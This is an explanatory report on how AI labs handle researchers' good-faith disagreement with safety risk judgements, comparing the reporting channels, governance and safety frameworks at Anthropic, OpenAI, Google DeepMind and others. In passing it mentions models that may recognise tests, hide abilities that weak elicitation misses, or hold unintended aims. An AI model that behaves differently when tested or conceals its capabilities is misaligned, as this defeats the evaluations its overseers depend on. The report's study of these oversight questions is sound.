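# Scientific Dissent in AI Labs When the Safety Policy Was Followed

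## How does disagreeing with a risk judgement differ from reporting a broken rule?

Scientific dissent in an AI company means claiming in good faith that the company's safety rules, tests or conclusions about a danger are wrong or incomplete, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. Reporting a violation means alleging that someone broke a law, a company policy or the company's published safety commitments. Both can concern the same model and even the same test, but they need different kinds of response.

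The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely judge the dangers of their own products, using written policies. A company can follow its policy at every step and still reach a conclusion that one of its scientists thinks is mistaken.

### How a lab reaches a risk judgement

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and decides whether to train, use or release a model. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

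Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or more analysis. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

Staff then run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can hide an ability that a determined user would reach with a cleverer prompt, and models often do better once they can run code or search the web. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared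 twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and reported that an evaluation without elicitation may significantly underestimate the model.

The next step is a written argument. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the catastrophic risks of the company's models and of its reasons for going ahead, and colleagues comment on its methods and gaps. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the case on misaligned models, meaning models with aims that their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

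A lab's risk judgement is its conclusion about how dangerous a model is and whether to go ahead with it. Executives make this judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the safety policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision.

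Some of these decisions depend almost entirely on a number. In the version of xAI's framework that METR compared, the company would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Most frameworks rely less on numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Competent people can disagree about such assessments.

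### Three kinds of dissent

A researcher may think that the rule omits a danger. When METR compared the companies' frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind's covered harmful manipulation of people, while OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An OpenAI employee who thought manipulation was a severe risk could have complained that the framework left it out, but could not have named anyone who had broken the framework's rules.

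Or the researcher may accept that the test was run and the score is correct, but think that the evaluation cannot support the lab's conclusion. A person can hold this view and still agree with the conclusion. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026 but still affirmed that the risk was low.

Someone can also accept both the rule and the evidence but think the final judgement is wrong. Under Anthropic's policy, the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it can base part of its argument on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. Two people with the same test results can disagree about either argument.

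Someone who thinks the policy leaves out a danger wants a new rule, someone who thinks an evaluation was weak wants another test, and someone who disputes only the final judgement wants the executives to change their minds.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab's framework requires it to test every new model before release to see whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluation team runs the test on time, and the model scores below the threshold. The written assessment concludes that the risk is low, and the executives approve the release. A researcher at the lab thinks the team put too little effort into elicitation, because it asked each question once, gave the model no tools and did no extra training to stop it refusing. The researcher believes the model might have crossed the threshold with two more weeks of work.

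If the framework required only a test before release, nobody broke it. The researcher's complaint is scientific dissent, a claim that the evaluation cannot support the conclusion. If the team had run the test after the release, or recorded attempts it never made, the researcher would have a violation to report, regardless of what the model can do.

The harder cases depend on what elicitation the framework requires, and real frameworks vary a good deal. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, committed the company to at least basic fine-tuning (further training) so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused less. Under that version, the invented team broke a rule, and anyone with its logs could show this. OpenAI's framework describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available scaffolds (software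 that lets a model use tools and work in steps). An investigator could count refusals, but specialists would argue over which scaffold was best.

Google DeepMind's text mentions only "appropriate scaffolding", and Anthropic's current policy promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. The researcher could call the thin test a breach of either phrase, but settling that would require deciding how much effort the science required, which is the original disagreement. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Under that standard, whether elicitation was too thin is a question of compliance, but only an expert on elicitation can answer it.

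A real case close to the invented one comes from October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed where it had fallen short of the policy's letter. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The first shortfall could be found by checking the dates, and by Anthropic's account the delay did some good, because the teams used it to refine their elicitation. The missing techniques bore more directly on whether the results were right, so how plainly something breaks a rule is a poor guide to how much it matters for safety. Anthropic also judged that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". That was a scientific judgement, and a researcher could agree that the techniques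 were missing and still dispute it.

### Why the difference matters

An investigator checks a violation report by comparing what people did with what the rule required. The evidence is mostly dates, logs and messages, and the investigator often doesn't need to know much about AI. In the invented case, the investigator would confirm that the test took place on time and close the file without addressing the researcher's point. To settle the disagreement, someone has to reassess the science by reading the prompts, judging what a capable attacker would add, and perhaps running the test again. That takes expertise and access to the model. It also takes some independence from the team that did the work, but inside a single company, the people who know the test best may well have designed it.

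External reviews have the same limit if they cover only procedure. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its policy, and that review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The invented lab would pass such a review because it followed its policy.

Companies still have reasons not to halt whenever a researcher disagrees. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so more effort might always have found more, and a lab that stopped for that reason alone would never release anything. Dissenters can also be wrong, and two more weeks might leave the invented model's score unchanged. Anthropic also sees a drawback in one company pausing alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

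OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees who disagree with an outcome to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, but it helps the invented lab little, because the researcher disputes whether the reasoning was sound. A more useful question is whether the missing work could plausibly have raised the score above the threshold. The researcher's point is serious if the model fell just short and weaker if it fell far short, though a large gain from better elicitation is still possible. The lab needs someone who understands the test to say which is the case.

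### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, was an early public statement of the gap (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

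It followed news the month before that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose their vested equity, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, yet have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements keep employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection does not solve this because it centres on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned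 them were not yet regulated. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises an article in which Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point: employees have a right to report illegal conduct, but that right does not help them if being unsafe is legal. The law has since changed in part, and OpenAI's current policy tells staff that they may take potentially catastrophic safety issues to California's attorney general.

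The letter called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and would not punish such criticism by hindering vested economic benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
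3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public or with those same bodies, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first.

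"Risk-related concerns" is broad enough to include scientific dissent, so the researcher in the invented case could have used these routes without alleging a breach. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, described a similar predicament at the time, saying that OpenAI's safety framework was thorough but that the teams carrying it out might have little recourse if they got too little time to do the work adequately. The four principles would let such a team raise its concerns with people who have expertise, but would not oblige anyone to answer or to re-examine the test.

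OpenAI's reply did not address the requests one by one. In a statement to the *New York Times*, reprinted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said OpenAI would continue to engage with governments and civil society. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders.

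Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, speaking for himself, thought that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement. He argued that such disclosures could be dangerous in themselves and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. "Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, since the principle applies only after other processes have failed. But the signatories did not say who decides that a process has failed, and in a scientific dispute a dissenter may sincerely see an unwelcome answer as a failure of the process.

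OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns took longer to cover dissent. The version that OpenAI (2024) issued in October, four months after the letter, listed AI safety issues as reportable only if they violated law, regulation or company policy. The January 2026 version has a separate category for good-faith concerns that a model could cause harm, which employees can raise without alleging a violation.

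## What do the labs' internal channels do with a warning that alleges no violation?

At OpenAI, an employee who thinks a risk judgement is wrong can raise it with the company's Compliance team, which checks whether the right people made the decision and knew enough when they made it. Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, so an employee there would raise the same warning in ordinary discussion or in a general forum for safety suggestions. Neither company's published reporting policy provides for redoing the disputed science.

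### OpenAI's two tracks

On 12 January, OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page policy from 2024 with a thirteen-page one, which was still current in July. The new policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it sorts what they might report into two classes.

Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or endangers workplace health and safety. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that an OpenAI model, product or service could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include insufficient mitigations for known risks, emerging risks from new model capabilities, and "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses).

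The classes don't quite match the distinction between dissent and violation reports. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI Safety Concern. In AI safety matters, it counts breaches of law as misconduct, but breaches of company policy only if they were intentional. A team that skipped a required test by mistake would therefore apparently face the milder procedure, even though it broke a rule.

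OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, a security team or the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs and which accepts anonymous reports. For safety concerns, OpenAI prefers that employees first discuss them during research, product development and launches. Anyone who is unsure how to do that, feels uncomfortable doing it or thinks the issue needs more attention can go to Compliance at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line. After that, the two kinds of report are handled differently.

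| | Misconduct report | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, or did they decide, on sufficient information? |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, together with subject matter experts |
| Method | Documents and interviews | A review, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
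| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, as a target; an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None stated |
| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to policies and processes; Compliance may notify the board's Audit Committee | Closure, or escalation to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

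OpenAI says the safety review is not a formal investigation because its purpose is to help the company make the best decisions by giving staff extra ways to offer input. It also cautions that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction". Given this and the advice that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, employees can use the channel to get a warning to the decision makers but not to appeal against their decisions.

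OpenAI's 2026 rules are still an improvement on the earlier version. That version referred concerns about launches, research plans and other business choices to the teams responsible for the subject, so a complaint about a launch could go to the people who had planned it (OpenAI, 2024). It also asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation. That is ordinary advice in a fraud case, but a scientist who doubts a test result usually has to run more tests to support the doubt. The 2026 version drops this request, puts Compliance between the dissenter and the responsible team, and opens a route to the board.

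### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic first published its *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* in December 2025 and updated it in February 2026. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An employee can raise a suspicion informally or file a formal report, by name or anonymously, and can choose who receives it. The board receives quarterly updates.

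The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, described the first version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI said that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), except those about the RSO's own behaviour, which go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the reporting policy and to have insiders and outsiders review it. AIWI knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly made such a promise.

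The policy covers only noncompliance with the RSP. A researcher who thinks that the RSP leaves out a danger, or that colleagues followed it faithfully and got the wrong answer, is not reporting noncompliance. Anthropic handles lawbreaking and misconduct unrelated to the RSP under other rules, including a separate Safety and Compliance policy. In December 2025, AIWI described these other rules as not yet public.

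By July 2026, Anthropic had put a one-paragraph summary of its wider whistleblowing arrangements on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices. It lists three channels for safety concerns:

- an emergency system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services
- a "general concern sharing forum for suggesting safety improvements"
- an anonymous channel for potential violations of the RSP

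The forum is the only channel that fits scientific dissent. Anthropic does not say in the summary who reads the forum, whether anyone must reply, or whether an unanswered concern can reach the board.

The unpublished rules may go further. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies which concerns their whistleblowing policies explicitly covered, and published the answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic ticked every category, including "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". So a dissenter at Anthropic may well have a formal channel. Staff can presumably read its terms, but outsiders can't, nor can they learn from the survey answer how Anthropic handles a report.

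### The invented case in both companies

The researcher in the invented case thinks the biological weapons test was too weak because the testers asked each question once and gave the model no tools. The model scored below the threshold, and the executives approved its release.

OpenAI would first expect the researcher to argue this out with the evaluation team and in the launch discussions. If that failed, the researcher could write to Compliance. A compliance officer would read the report and bring in subject matter experts, since judging it takes knowledge of elicitation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards and could hire outside experts without asking permission. The policy does not specify whether internal or outside experts will review a safety concern. The check for conflicts of interest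 appears only in the misconduct procedure, so the policy's text would not prevent Compliance from asking the people who designed the test.

Compliance's response depends on what the decision makers knew. If the written assessment left out that the model had no tools, the executives approved the release without a fact that bears directly on the risk, and Compliance has a strong reason to escalate. But if the assessment described the limits of the test, and the Safety Advisory Group discussed them and still recommended release, Compliance could conclude that the decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement" and close the matter. It could do so even if the researcher is right that two more weeks of work would push the score over the threshold.

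Compliance would tell the researcher when the review was over, but OpenAI sets no date for this. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed the 2026 policy's deadlines of two business days and thirty days, but OpenAI wrote them into the procedure for misconduct. If the release is a week away, the review may finish too late to affect it, and could then help only with the next decision or with a withdrawal.

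But both kinds of report get the same protection against retaliation. OpenAI asks only for a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", which the researcher clearly has. The company forbids dismissal, demotion and harassment in response, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so people could dispute whether a poor review after a complaint was retaliatory. Because retaliation is misconduct, a researcher who lost responsibilities after complaining would be entitled to an investigation under the stricter procedure. OpenAI would then gather documents and interview witnesses about the manager's behavior, but it has not promised to investigate the test in the same way.

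None of this would let the researcher publish the test logs to force an answer. On the page that presents the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids current and former employees to do except in legally protected disclosures.

At Anthropic, the researcher could object while colleagues were commenting on the draft Risk Report, or could post in the general forum. Anthropic has not published what question a forum reader must answer about a post or what response the researcher would get. It says its channels have confidentiality protections so that employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but it has not published whether those protections are as detailed for a forum post as for a noncompliance report.

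The researcher could also try to report the disagreement as noncompliance, by arguing that the thin test fell short of the "significant effort" that the RSP promises. The report would then have a named recipient, could be anonymous, and would be covered by a published policy against retaliation. Anthropic also treats internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, although AIWI could not tell on what legal basis.

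But the report would normally go to the RSO, who approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive and so might be reviewing a judgement the RSO had helped make. It could go to the president if the researcher presented it as a complaint about the RSO's behaviour, but that is a much more serious accusation than the researcher set out to make. A reviewer who decided that the effort had been significant would reject the report, regardless of what the model could do with tools. When a policy gives violation reports the clearest procedure and protection, researchers have some reason to describe a scientific disagreement as a breach. OpenAI's wider category largely avoids that problem, but its procedure is looser.

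### What other companies publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and AIWI reported the same in January 2026. The whistleblowing material they do publish is mostly about misconduct.

Under Google's code of conduct, staff can take a question or concern to their manager, HR or the company's ethics office. Its parent company, Alphabet, also runs a helpline and says on its reporting page that staff and contractors can use it to report misconduct anonymously. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the code. The reporting page has a broader ban that covers "raising a concern", but neither document sets out a procedure for a dispute over an evaluation.

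Google DeepMind described more generous internal rules in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. It ticked the category for safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy. It also said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, and that people can escalate a report inside the company and to regulators if it misses a deadline. OpenAI does not promise a dissenting researcher any of that. If Google applies these rules to scientific dissent as written, its researchers have a better procedure than OpenAI's, but its internal policies are not public, and this description is its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google the highest overall score, 4.9 out of 10, just ahead of OpenAI with 4.8 and Anthropic with 4.7. The scores predate the 2026 policies, and Google's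 could have depended heavily on rules that outsiders had not read.

Google pointed to its internal channels again in November 2026, after DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google said staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned in October, said he had raised the clause in a protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. At the end of October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, though existing contracts stayed as they were.

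Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy in 2025. The code itself describes reporting channels, investigations and a ban on retaliation. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called the policy's quality scores reasonable but judged that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Alphabet replied when a journalist asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

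xAI's answers to the 2025 survey leave the least room for dissent. Of the kinds of concern that the Future of Life Institute listed, xAI ticked only violations of law. It gave no timelines for handling reports, and its policy did not explicitly prohibit any of the specific forms of retaliation on the list. The company has stated publicly that employees can go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The invented researcher, who sees a weak test and no broken law, would have no internal channel that xAI has described.

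The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai either. Alibaba's code of ethics mentions whistleblower procedures for violations of law and company policies. Microsoft appears in neither the institute's index nor AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign table comparing six developers.

### The case for ordinary discussion, and its critics

In the policy, OpenAI explains why it wants researchers to start with their colleagues: "Evaluating, discussing and resolving such concerns can be a high context endeavor". The people in a launch meeting know which tests the team ran, what the model did in other experiments and which safeguards will surround it, but a compliance officer who gets a two-page report through a hotline knows none of this. In the invented case, an evaluator might explain in five minutes that an earlier version of the model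 had failed badly even with tools.

In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that safety and research debates "happen every day at OpenAI, often spirited and highly critical", and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express reprinted their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders were defending the dismissal of three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, an accusation the researchers dispute, so they had reason to present the company's culture favorably.

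The need for context is a good reason to have specialists judge a scientific dispute, but a much weaker reason for their review to have no deadline, no conflict-of-interest check and no written answer on the scientific point. OpenAI could keep discussion as the normal route and add all three for the few disputes that discussion doesn't settle.

AIWI makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's policy in general, but it called the 2026 version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy that any leading AI company had published. It judged that the new version addressed, at least in part, eight of the thirteen recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the 2024 version, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. One improvement was a larger role for Compliance. The legal team had been heavily involved under the old rules, which both AIWI and Transformer saw as a conflict of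 interest because the same lawyers would have to defend the company.

AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. It also found no way for people to appeal an outcome or go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The lack of an appeal is particularly hard on scientific dissenters, because they can't point to the record as a reporter can when an investigator gets a date or a log entry wrong. Once Compliance has closed their concern, they can only argue that the experts it consulted misjudged the test, and they need another expert to hear that argument.

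Another criticism is that the promise of protection may not be enforceable. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which in the United States means that the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly says that it does and the employment contract doesn't contradict it. So where no statute protects a dissenter, the ban on retaliation may depend entirely on the company's willingness to apply it. Transformer adds that someone who loses a job at OpenAI may also lose large future payouts.

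Even with an enforceable ban on retaliation, the employee would still have to prove why she was dismissed. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the colleagues who remain draw their own conclusions.

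AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is. By AIWI's own figures, the whistleblowers in 75 percent of successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had gone to their employer first, so one would expect internal whistleblowers to make up most of the retaliation cases too. The retaliation cases also involve alleged lawbreaking, often with a culprit who has a motive to retaliate, so they are weak evidence about what happens to a scientist who questions an evaluation. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern is sensible even if the risk is small.

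Better evidence would have to come from the companies, and they publish very little of it. None of the six developers in AIWI's table had released figures on how its reporting system is used and what comes of the reports. AIWI notes that Anthropic once shared some usage information informally, in a review with METR. It would like companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that a company under voluntary self-policing "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for such disclosure.

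For scientific dissent, the most useful figures would be how many safety concerns Compliance closed at the first review, how many it sent to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and how many led to a new test. OpenAI could publish these numbers every year without naming a model or an employee. A high closure rate would not prove that the company ignores its scientists, since many concerns may be mistaken or already known to the people in charge. But if no concern had ever led to a new test, researchers would have good reason to doubt that the channel was worth using.

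## Who makes the final risk decision, and who can overrule a researcher?

Top executives make the final risk decision at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google DeepMind leaves it to internal committees. In their published frameworks, none of the three companies gives a researcher or safety team a veto over a release, or promises to record or answer a minority view. But Anthropic sends staff comments on its Risk Reports to its board, so a dissenter can reach the board without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

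### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the draft Risk Report with comments from staff and, usually, from trusted outsiders. They make "the ultimate determination". Anthropic promises that once they have approved the report, they will promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal feedback.

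The LTBT is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that it advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, and that its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

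The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it, and the RSP contains no procedure for reversing the decision. The board could presumably still overrule the chief executive, as company boards generally can, and the trust could replace directors who refused to do so. But replacing directors is a clumsy way to settle a technical dispute, such as whether a biology test used enough prompts.

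The board and the trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic concluded that one of its models could help a novice make a biological weapon despite the safeguards, but wanted to keep offering it because a rival's model already gave the same help. The chief executive and the RSO could not approve that report on their own. If Anthropic also judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, it would have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

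This is a sensible exception, because almost any release looks acceptable if a competitor has done something worse. But the RSP doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". It makes the RSO responsible for interpreting the policy, so the RSO may end up deciding whether their own decision needs approval from above.

The exception also wouldn't help the researcher in the invented case, who thinks a biological weapons test was too weak. That lab concluded that the risk was low, so it didn't need to cite what its rivals were doing. A weak test makes such a conclusion easier to reach, and the executives can then approve the report without the board.

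### Can a comment carry a dissent to the board?

The hypothetical researcher would do better to write the objection into the comments on the draft. The RSP requires the executives to pass on the internal feedback and makes no exception for comments they disagree with. A comment that the test could not support the conclusion should therefore reach the board and the trust, even though it alleges no noncompliance. Removing it from the file would arguably violate the RSP, and the researcher could then report that violation as well.

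But the researcher might never find out what the board received. Anthropic does not specify in the RSP who may comment on a draft, whether the board gets the full comments or a summary, or whether commenters can check what the board saw. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year could check whether the board received the comments, but by then the decision might be many months old.

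Nobody has to answer the comment either. Anthropic "may" use feedback to improve the report, and the directors have no duty to ask about an objection. If they receive sixty pages of comments, mostly about wording, they could easily miss an important objection.

Some researchers may also lack the evidence they need to object. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted Risk Report. Since July 2026 it has promised this to at least 200 employees, while others with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it is growing and that some information is both material to the risk assessment and highly sensitive. The restriction is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can check the whole argument.

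Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP sets out the feedback procedure and the notice to the board only for Risk Reports. A dissent about that model might therefore reach the directors only with the next report, although Anthropic also briefs the trust regularly. For some models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next report must discuss whether the decision still seems reasonable, so the dissenter would get a second chance to comment.

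### OpenAI's advisory group and its board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns more of the work to one committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Before a release, staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and anything that should affect their interpretation. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", such as a biology laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

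The invented researcher's complaint fits this process quite well. The testers gave the model no tools, which should affect how people interpret the score, so this fact belongs in the Capabilities Report. The framework also lets the SAG consider how robust the method was. A deep dive would provide the further testing that the complaint calls for.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can reject the SAG's advice or decide without its participation. In OpenAI's words, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't block a launch simply by failing to reach a conclusion. But leadership's power to decide without the SAG isn't limited to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast track.

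Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who disagrees with the chair has no stated right to attach a separate opinion.

The board sits above the chief executive and "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" where necessary. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The committee's power became clearer in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI's corporate restructuring on terms that let the SSC require safeguards, up to halting a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee until September 2024.

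OpenAI's board therefore has an explicit power to reverse a risk decision, which Anthropic's policy does not spell out. But OpenAI doesn't promise to send staff objections to the board or the SSC routinely. The committee would hear of the invented researcher's objection if it asked the right question, if the SAG or leadership raised it, or if Compliance escalated it.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

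The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to stop further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text described safeguards only for High, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI had already tightened security and monitoring, and some work on Astra continued under the new rules. It also promised to revise the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the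 model had reached Critical and reported that the company had restarted a large training run on 28 August and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

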